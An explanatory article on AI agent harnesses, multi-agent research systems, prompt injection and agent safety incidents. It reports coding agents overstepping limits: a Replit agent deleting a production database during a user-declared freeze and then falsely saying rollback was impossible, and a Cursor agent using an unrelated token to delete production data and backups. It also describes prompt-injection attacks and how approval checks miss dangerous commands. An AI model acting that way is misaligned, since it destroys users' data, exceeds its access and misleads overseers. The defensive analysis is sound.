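Anthropic's best-known example of tool design comes from building an agent for SWE-bench. The agent made errors with relative file paths, which start from the current folder. If it moves into `tests`, for example, the path `src/auth.ts` points to a file that doesn't exist. An absolute path such as `/project/src/auth.ts` points to the same file from any folder. Anthropic changed the tools to use absolute paths, which eliminated the errors. A reminder in the prompt would have been less dependable. Anthropic spent more time on this agent's tools than on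 its overall prompt.

### mini-SWE-agent: back to the shell

In 2025 the researchers behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent released a much smaller agent without any of the special commands. The project page for mini-swe-agent asks, "What if our agent was 100x simpler, and still worked nearly as well?" The main class has about 100 lines of Python, with a little more for the environment and the connection to the model. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, describes a loop that amounts to this:

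```
messages = instructions + task
repeat until finished:
    reply = call_model(messages)
    command = extract_command(reply)
    output = run_in_shell(command)
    messages = messages + reply + output
```

The only tool is bash, a standard Linux shell. In the 2025 version, the model wrote a command in its reply, and the harness found it and ran it, without using the model suppliers' tool-calling interfaces.

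This agent solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified when the SWE-bench team announced it, and the mini-swe-agent page later reported over 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In 2024, a shell agent solved 11% of Lite. The scores aren't directly comparable because Verified is a different subset, which human reviewers chose and which still contains some faulty tests. But the two agents have much the same interface, and the choice of subset is unlikely to explain most of such a large difference, so most of it probably comes from improvements in the models.

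Guo and colleagues describe one way a shell became sufficient for a high score. Developers increasingly train models in interactive environments, where the models learn to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from mistakes. A model trained this way has less need for a special command to prevent bad edits, though better tools might still improve its results.

A small experiment by the SWE-bench team in 2025 suggests that even a minimal harness leaves room for improvement. The team had mini-SWE-agent choose at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 for each model call. The combination scored higher than either model alone, with the same tools and simple loop.

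### The case for harness engineering

Many developers still believe the harness decides how well an agent performs, and they often cite public leaderboards. *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6's results across harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA and 81.8% in ForgeCode.

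A gap of 24 points with the same model is large, but a leaderboard isn't a controlled experiment. Different teams submit the entries, and they can tune their harnesses for the benchmark or use different settings. It is also hard to tell which part of a harness helped. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of harnesses from another public leaderboard and found the data too coarse to separate the components.

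*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers kept Qwen3.6-27B unchanged and used Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its harness. Claude read records of failed runs and proposed changes to the prompts, background information, control code and settings. The researchers screened these proposals on training tasks, then tested the best harness on tasks not used to develop it, with three attempts at each.

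Scores rose on all seven benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the success rate went from 36.1% to 45.4%, and on AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone and computer apps, from 41.3% to 56.7%. The smallest gain, 5.1 points on SWE-bench, was measured on only 26 test tasks and could easily be due to chance. The other six gains were statistically significant.

Much of the improvement came from repairing one fault. The model often used up its whole reasoning allowance and returned an empty reply. The improved harness added a few lines of control code that detected the empty reply and switched reasoning off only after one had occurred. On a coding benchmark, neither a token budget 16 times larger nor switching reasoning off throughout produced the same gain. A competing method that could change only the prompt made no statistically significant improvement on any of the five benchmarks where Luo and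 colleagues compared the two.

These repairs didn't suit every model. On competition mathematics, the changes developed for the 27B model also helped a larger Qwen model, which had the same fault. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite fault of reasoning too little. The Qwen changes lowered its score by 1.5 points, while a change that made it reason more raised it by 15.3. Adding that change to the larger Qwen model's improved harness lowered that model's score by 15.7 points. The study therefore supports engineering a harness for a particular model, but not expecting one elaborate harness to be best for all models.

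An elaborate harness can also make an agent perform worse. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SkVM*, tested eight models in three harnesses using skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of tasks. In the subset of results they plot, changing the harness affected scores about as much as changing the model. On one scheduling task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100 in a bare harness that could only read files, write files and run commands. With the same skill in OpenCode, a fuller harness, it scored 0 because a malformed name in its JSON output made the whole output unreadable to software. Chen and colleagues attribute the mistake to the long tool documentation that OpenCode adds to the prompt.

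### The case for a minimal loop

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has compared commercial harnesses with its own general-purpose ones. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in a harness called Triframe.

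Neither commercial harness was significantly better. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The commercial harness was the more elaborate one only in the Opus test, which compared Claude Code with ReAct's simple loop. In the GPT-5 test, Codex ran a simple loop, while Triframe used several model calls to propose and rate each action.

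METR's tests may understate what the commercial harnesses can do. The harnesses were built mainly for work with a person present, but METR ran them unattended. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR also considered its adaptations of the two harnesses rough. It tried quadrupling Claude Code's token budget, but this barely changed the result.

The METR and Terminal-Bench results can be reconciled. Claude Code had the lowest of the three Terminal-Bench scores that Vaughan compares, and METR found no advantage for it over a simple loop. A harness can have many features without being well suited to unattended tasks, and another team can still gain a lot by designing for them.

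Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, argue that a minimal loop should do very little itself but let the model write code to build whatever else it needs. Their system, JAZ, centres on a function called `invoke`. The model writes Python code in a session that keeps its variables from one step to the next, and that code can call `invoke` again to start another agent. Everything the model sees, including the original request and the history of the session, is also a variable. In most harnesses the model can only read its history, but in JAZ it can also search it, filter it or pass it to another agent.

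The researchers tested this on StuLife, which simulates a student's semester as 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. A run can take thousands of model calls, far more than fit in one context window. They ran each system three times, always with the small model GPT-5.4 nano. On the 207 tasks that required information from more than 50 tasks earlier, JAZ succeeded 69.9% of the time. Letta, a harness with a purpose-built memory system, succeeded 61.8% of the time at more than twice the cost. A version of JAZ without the request and history variables succeeded only 32.0% of the time. JAZ's lead over Letta was much smaller across all 939 graded tasks, at 72.6% to 70.9%.

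The difference showed in an exam question that depended on a lecture about a fictional protocol from 497 tasks earlier. In one run, JAZ had by then handed its work to a fresh agent 69 times, passing on the complete history each time. The model could write its own code to search that history, so it searched for the protocol names, found the lectures and answered correctly. Letta's agent had to search with a tool its designers had built in advance, which couldn't match exact text and returned messages about protocols with similar names.

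In a second test, on AppWorld, a larger model wrote instructions and tools for the small one and revised them as results came in. JAZ succeeded on 74.2% of tasks, compared with 69.9% for ACE, a harness designed for this kind of self-improvement, and 71.1% for the version without the extra variables. The standard errors were between one and two points, so either lead could be due to chance.

JAZ also had more help than the word "minimal" suggests, although the model wrote its own searches. When the context window was nearly full, the harness prompted the agent to hand over its work and supplied a code template for doing so. Another check kept the agent working if it tried to stop before attempting every task.

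The paper's baselines also complicate its argument. CodeAct is an older and equally simple design in which the model acts by writing code. The official AppWorld version of CodeAct scored 48.2%, while Li and colleagues' own version scored 67.5% with the same small model. On StuLife, two versions of CodeAct with subordinate agents scored 30.2% and 60.0%. The researchers attribute the gaps to defects in the existing versions' prompts and Python sessions. The gaps are much larger than JAZ's lead over the specialised harnesses, which suggests that a simple loop still needs careful engineering.

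Li and colleagues expect the larger benefit to come from training models inside a loop like JAZ, so that the models learn to build their own tools and workflows. Their experiments used only prompting, so they did not test this prediction.

### Comparing models in the same harness

Because the harness affects the score, the SWE-bench team maintains a Bash Only leaderboard, on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of 113 long programming tasks in five languages, takes the same approach. According to Epoch AI, all its current entries use mini-SWE-agent, and each attempts every task four times.

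Willison thinks the shared prompt is important for comparing models fairly, but points out that such a leaderboard doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses or optimised prompts. The shared harness also may not be equally fair to every model. If a model tends to return empty replies and the harness can't recover from them, the model will lose marks that a few more lines of code in the harness could have saved. Anyone choosing a coding agent therefore needs results for the model in the harness they intend to use.

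## Anthropic's research agent: retrieval inside the loop

The coding agents described so far find most of what they need in one project's files. A research agent has to search the web or a large archive, and it often can't tell what to look for until it has read some of the material. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a Claude feature for this kind of research, in which several agents search at the same time and one of them writes the answer.

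### Retrieving once and retrieving in a loop

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is an older way to give a model outside material. In its basic form, a program divides documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and looks for the passages with the most similar vectors. A common measure of similarity between a question $q$ and a passage $p$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

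$$\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert p \rVert}$$

The program puts the top few passages into the context with the question, and the model answers in one call. This is a workflow, and the model can't request more passages.

Suppose an employee asks, "Who approves travel for the head of the Atlas project?" The answer is split between two passages in the company's archive. One says that Priya Nair leads Atlas from the Lisbon office, and the other says that travel requests from Lisbon go to Marta Lopes. The company has 30 offices, each with a similar passage about travel. A program that retrieves five passages will probably find the one about Atlas and a few about travel, but nothing in the question favours Lisbon over the other 29 offices. If the Lisbon passage is missing, the model can only guess or reply that it lacks the information.

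An agent with a search tool can find the answer in three iterations. It first searches for the head of Atlas and finds Nair and her office. It then searches for travel approval in Lisbon and finds Lopes. In the third iteration it gives the answer, and the loop ends. "Lisbon" in the second query came from the first result, so no program could have included it at the start. ReAct's Wikipedia reader worked this way in 2022.

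Retrieving 50 passages at once would also have caught the right one, along with a lot of irrelevant text. The loop can also fail, because the model decides when to stop and may answer after only one search. The two methods are easy to combine, because the agent's search tool can use the same vectors as RAG.

### A lead agent and its sub-agents

In Anthropic's system, a question goes first to a lead agent, which plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context. In 2025 the harness truncated contexts longer than 200,000 tokens, which could have removed an unsaved plan. The lead agent then creates sub-agents, usually three to five at once for a complex question. Each sub-agent works on one part of the question in its own loop, with its own context.

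A sub-agent searches, assesses the results and refines its next query. Its search results and dead ends stay in its own context, and it returns only its findings to the lead agent. The lead agent merges the findings and decides whether to create more sub-agents. When the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents to find the passages that support each claim. Because the citation agent starts from a finished report, the passage it cites for a claim may not be where the model got that claim.

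Early versions of the agent created as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions. They also gave sub-agents short, vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

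The lead agent's prompt also includes rules about effort. Simple fact-finding should use one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research more than ten sub-agents. These rules are only instructions, so they don't count as control in de Macedo's sense.

Running searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. But the lead agent had to wait for every sub-agent in a group to finish, and it couldn't redirect one that was going wrong.

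### A 90% gain and what it cost

On Anthropic's internal research eval, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, but Anthropic gives neither the two scores nor the number of questions. One task, which can be divided by company, was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The multi-agent system found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

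The article doesn't report whether both systems had the same token budget. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as chats. If the tasks were similar, a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to this extra token use. It analysed results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. This correlation doesn't prove that more tokens would have made a particular failed run succeed. Still, the 90.2% figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

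### The case against several agents

Yan (2025) advised most developers against multi-agent systems in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, published the day before Anthropic's article. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents working in parallel make decisions that conflict. For example, two agents building halves of the same website might unknowingly choose different date formats.

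This objection applies less to research, because sub-agents that only search can't damage each other's work. Anthropic also considered multi-agent systems a poor fit for tasks whose parts depend heavily on one another, including most coding.

In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still rejects swarms of agents that all write at once, but reports success with systems in which one agent writes and others review or advise. Cognition also lets a manager agent divide large jobs among other Devin agents, though making the results coherent took more work than the company expected.

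Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested one agent against several under more equal conditions. They ran up to nine models on six benchmarks with the same tools and prompts, and gave each arrangement the same total number of iterations. The arrangement closest to Anthropic's has a central agent that directs the others:

| Benchmark | One agent's score | Relative change with a central agent and sub-agents |
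|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The financial questions divided well, since one agent could read company filings while another read the news. The Minecraft tasks divided poorly, since a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The multi-agent version split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary.

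On web research, agents that discussed their findings with one another gained 9.2%, while agents that worked separately and had their answers simply joined lost 35%, so the way a system merges results seems to matter a good deal. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Kim and colleagues estimate that the multi-agent systems needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ the messages that agents write from it. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

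$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about the other. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of its context and that the messages contain nothing from outside $C$. A sub-agent that searches the web brings in material the lead agent never had, so the inequality applies better to merging findings than to searching for them.

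Tran and Kiela tested systems without tools on questions that take several steps of reasoning, and capped the tokens each system could use for thinking. At 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% and the best multi-agent arrangement, a debate, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the gap had almost closed, at 42.6% to 42.3%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a team of ten agents scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, 3.1 points above the best single agent. Anthropic had reported a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6, with 86.57% for multiple agents and 83.73% for one. Kim and colleagues had found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above about 45%, so a gain at this level is a little surprising.

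One of the single-agent runs for Opus 5 had a budget of ten million tokens, which makes this comparison more informative than the one from 2025. Anthropic estimates from token counts and tool delays that the ten-agent team was 5.9 times faster than that run. The team also cost more. On this evidence, several agents are worth paying for when a search splits easily into parts and the user is in a hurry, but they shouldn't be expected to double the score.

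### Why more text can mean worse answers

Sub-agents also keep each context short, which could matter because models can do worse with more text, even when it contains the answer. Among the studies Tran and Kiela cite, Du and colleagues (2025) found that length alone lowered performance even when retrieval was perfect, and Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models can miss information in the middle of a long context.

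Part of the explanation may lie in attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and $n$ irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The relevant token's weight is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

This is about 13% with 1,000 irrelevant tokens and about 0.15% with 100,000. The calculation shows how dilution can happen but not how much accuracy falls, because real models have many sets of attention weights and can learn to give relevant tokens much higher scores.

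Experiments on agents have had mixed results. SWE-agent performed worse when it viewed whole files, but the two newer models that Salle and colleagues tested did about as well with long contexts as with early compaction.

Tran and Kiela corrupted the context to see when a chain of agents would outperform a single agent. The chain did clearly better when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, both systems got worse, but the single agent still did better. Search results look more like the added sentences than like random tokens, so the experiment gives little support for using extra agents to cope with irrelevant pages. It also used only one fairly small model.

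Cognition's experience with code review suggests the opposite. Yan reports that a review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and that it works best when it starts without Devin's context. He thinks the agent notices more because its context is shorter. But an agent that hasn't seen the instructions also has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and that alone might explain the result.

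### Selecting, taking notes and fetching late

Besides compacting its history, a research agent can keep unnecessary text out of its context in the first place.

Anthropic found that its research agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so it instructed them to start with short, broad queries, look at what was available and then narrow the search. The agents also needed guidance on where to search, because a web search can't find information that exists only in a company's Slack messages.

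Anthropic's agents summarise finished stages of work and store the essentials in notes outside the context, as the lead agent does with its plan. This lets an agent remove material from its context without losing the essentials. An agent close to its context limit can hand over to a new sub-agent, which starts with a clean context and the notes.

Long-term memory works the same way. The harness provides tools that write to a file or database and read from it later. If the stored data outlasts the session, an agent can use it weeks afterwards. But the agent can recall only what an earlier call saved, and only if its search succeeds. Letta's agent failed at this search in the exam question about the fictional protocol.

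Agents can also leave long documents in files until they need them. Anthropic suggests that a sub-agent save a large output, such as a report or a table, and send the lead agent only a reference to it. The lead agent can then open the original instead of relying on a summary of a summary. In the Atlas example, a useful note would record "Nair, Lisbon office" and the location of the passage, so that the agent could check the passage again before answering.

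### Grading a research report

A coding task usually has tests to run, but a research report rarely has one correct form. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests combining several checks:

- **Support.** Do the sources the agent retrieved back up its claims?
- **Coverage.** Does the report contain the key facts that a good answer needs?
- **Source quality.** Are the sources authoritative, or just the first ones the search returned?

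Each check misses things that the others can catch. If the archive's page on Lisbon travel is out of date, an answer naming Marta Lopes is fully supported by that page but still wrong. A report with three well-supported facts may leave out a fourth that would change the conclusion.

Anthropic began testing the research system with about 20 questions typical of real use. A model graded each report for factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Grades from a single call covering all five criteria agreed best with those of human graders. In a later article, Anthropic recommends a separate call for each criterion, so the better method probably depends on the task. It also advises developers to check the model's grades frequently against those of human experts. Testers noticed that the early agents tended to choose websites written to rank highly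 in search engines over academic PDFs and personal blogs, so Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts.

DRACO is a benchmark of 100 research tasks based on real users' questions, and a model grades the answers against criteria written by experts. According to the Opus 5 system card, changing the grading model can move scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same. Formatting also affected scores, because Anthropic had been telling models to put their reports between special tags, and a complete report without the tags could score as empty. Anthropic now grades a file that the agent writes.

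A search agent can also find a test's answers online. In the Opus 4.6 tests, Anthropic flagged 11 of the multi-agent system's BrowseComp solutions as unintended. It blocked the leaks and ran the questions again, and the agents still answered 8 of the 11 correctly.

An eval for a research agent should include questions that don't need a search. If every test question needs one, developers may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's evals for web search in Claude included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and others the model should answer from what it already knew, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the evals.

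### When a web page gives instructions

Searching puts text written by strangers into the agent's context. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a malicious instruction in a tool result, such as a web page or an e-mail, to get the model to follow it as if it came from the user.

The attack exploits the agent's ability to respond to what it reads, which is also what makes the loop useful. In the Atlas example, a word from the first result shaped the next search. Without that ability, the agent would be no better than a single retrieval. The user's instructions and the retrieved pages reach the model in the same sequence of tokens, and role labels like those in Codex's prompts don't guarantee that the model will treat them differently.

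Models have become better at resisting these attacks. Anthropic tested several models on 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because each attack had worked on more than one model. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

A low success rate per attempt gives less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. In another test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. Adding a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. Some of Anthropic's products also have a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool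 calls. Both safeguards can miss an attack.

Limits on an agent's access still work after the model has followed a malicious instruction. Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and take actions for the user, so the safest design withholds one or the other. One agent could read the public web without access to private files, leaving it none to leak, while another searches the company's documents without access to the web. The lead agent would still receive both sets of findings, so it shouldn't be able to send e-mail or publish anything without a person's approval. Once it has both, even web searches need restrictions, because a query sends text to an outside server.

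These limits don't protect the report's content. A malicious page might cause the model to leave out a competitor's product or repeat a false claim without taking any forbidden action. A check that compares claims with sources could pass the result, because the false claim would match the page it came from. To catch it, a grader or reader would have to check whether the page was a reliable source.

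## A coding agent that deleted a production database

An agent can do serious damage without any attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, whose customers build and run software in a web browser, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin was trying "vibe coding", which means describing an app in ordinary language and having an agent write the code. The Stack reported that this agent used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

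### Lemkin's account

Lemkin posted about the project on X as he worked. He had declared a "code and action freeze", and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to SFist (2025), he also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings in capital letters.

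On the ninth day, according to SaaStr, some database queries returned no results and the agent ran destructive commands. These commands deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. A post by Lemkin dated 18 July, which appears in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, puts the deletion on 17 July.

The commands reached live data because the app used one database for both development and production, and the agent had direct access to it. SaaStr concedes that nobody there had realised this.

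Replit has a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier checkpoint. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that rollback did not cover databases. Both statements were false. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes.

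### What Replit confirmed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He said Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. According to a Replit announcement listed by PulseAugur, apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data.

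The company's statements therefore support Lemkin's account of the deletion, the shared database and the possibility of recovery. They are vaguer about the freeze, since Masad acknowledged the "'code freeze' pain" without saying what instructions the agent had received. Accounts also differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin did it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit was able to recover it.

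Lemkin never published his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, as The Stack noted. Without a transcript, outsiders can't check the eleven warnings or the order of the commands. They also can't tell whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's context when it requested the deletion, or whether something like compaction had removed it.

There is only weak evidence for the claim in several reports that the agent tried to cover up what it had done. One piece of evidence is that the agent made up data, but Tom's Hardware lists fake data among Lemkin's complaints from day eight, before the deletion. The other is the agent's false claim about rollback. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation, and Replit (2025) listed that access among its changes for 1 August, so ignorance would explain the false claim at least as well as concealment.

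The agent's explanation that it "panicked" deserves similar caution. Lemkin had asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contained most of what the agent then confessed. The model generated its answer after the event, from a context that included the accusation, so the answer isn't a record of what led it to run the commands. The agent's rating of the disaster as 95 out of 100, also given when prompted, is no more informative.

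### A similar deletion in 2026

In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by the company's founder, Crane, says the agent did this with a single nine-second API call to the hosting company Railway. The post describes the mechanism more exactly than anything published about Replit.

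The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to a summary of Crane's account on Bubbles, it ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which also held the backups. It found a token, a password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting production volumes and required no confirmation.

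Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back. It also advises some scepticism, because part of the story comes from the agent's own report. It is easier to establish what access the token gave than why the agent used it.

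### Instructions and constraints

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction. It could make a forbidden command less likely, but no software compared the model's requests with it. A constraint is a rule that software enforces, which makes it control in de Macedo's sense. The two versions of a freeze might look like this:

```
instruction:  context = context + "NO MORE CHANGES"
constraint:   database.revoke_write_access(agent)
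```

Under the second version, the agent's login can read the tables but can't alter or delete them. If the model requests a deletion, the database rejects it and the model receives an error in the next iteration. It's safer to put the rule in the database than to have the harness look for dangerous commands, because an agent can put a deletion in a script with a harmless name and run that.

SaaStr says Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce, so Lemkin could only repeat the instruction. Replit later added a Plan Mode, in which a user can discuss the project without the agent changing the code. SaaStr doubted that this amounted to a real freeze. The agent can still make changes in the ordinary Build mode, so a freeze would last only until somebody switched back to it.

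Enforced rules take effort to write. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Twelve enforced those permissions deterministically, either with ordinary code or by asking the user. None of the 21 fully combined deterministic enforcement with formally defined rules and little work for the user. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents, which tended either to ask for approval often or to let an AI reviewer decide, with little explanation.

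### Four constraints that would have helped

Within days of the deletion, Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and production. According to Replit's documentation, the `DATABASE_URL` variable now points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The same commands would now delete test records instead. But separation didn't protect PocketOS, because its agent was already working in staging and could access a token that worked on production.

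Under the principle of least privilege, a program's credentials should give it only the access its job requires. The PocketOS deletion would have failed if the token the agent found had been limited to web domains. Agents can also give others too much access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to grant a role with full administrative control, but an automated check stopped it.

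**Approval before irreversible actions.** Railway could have held the deletion until a person confirmed it outside the agent's session. But the text of a command may not reveal its effects to the approver. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that exactly matched the user's request. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment. The other, a database migration, also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automated approval allowed both. The researchers' system, CAPER, tries a command in a sandbox and gives the approver a report of its effects. The migration report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so CAPER blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record of what the command did.

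A backup should require a credential that the agent doesn't have, and its owner should test that it can be restored. Lemkin's data survived because the agent had not destroyed the checkpoints, although it claimed it had. PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume they were meant to protect. Replit's *Data recovery* now lets users roll development databases back to a checkpoint and restore production databases to a chosen moment, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

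Restoring a database reverses only some of the harm. It can lose legitimate changes made since the backup, and it can't recall an e-mail that the agent has sent. According to a guide quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback also reverts the AI's conversation context, so anyone investigating an incident should save a copy of the conversation first.

### How closely people supervise agents

Of these four constraints, only approval depends on someone paying attention every time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at how people supervise Claude Code, which at the time required the user to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

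Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of Anthropic's internal data fits the idea that experienced users' trust in the agent is justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

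The same figures are also consistent with users paying less attention. Experienced users left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and we can't tell from the data whether they were watching and satisfied or not watching at all. Interruptions should also increase somewhat when people stop approving each step, because interrupting is then their main way to object. The Decoder interpreted the study as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom without intervening much more often.

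Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a dangerous action. Watching an agent also prevents damage only if the person can react in time, and nobody was likely to stop the PocketOS deletion in nine seconds.

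The trend may partly reflect who the experienced users are. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user and may have supervised the agent differently from the start. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 individual tool calls made through its public API. Claude labelled 73% as having some human involvement and only 0.8% as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic couldn't link the calls into complete sessions or see whether a customer reviewed the results later, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. The classification therefore can't show how often an irreversible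 action was also a mistake.

### Whether approval catches dangerous commands

Anthropic's August 2026 article has more direct evidence about whether people pay attention to permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

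Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

These results favour a product change that Anthropic was announcing, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The fall in vigilance over a session is harder to dismiss, and it matches the "approval fatigue" described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can also become less attentive as their trust grows, and miss an unsafe command because they believe, correctly, that nearly all commands are safe.

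Approval by a model, like approval by a person, is not a deterministic constraint. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the auto mode classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated it as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

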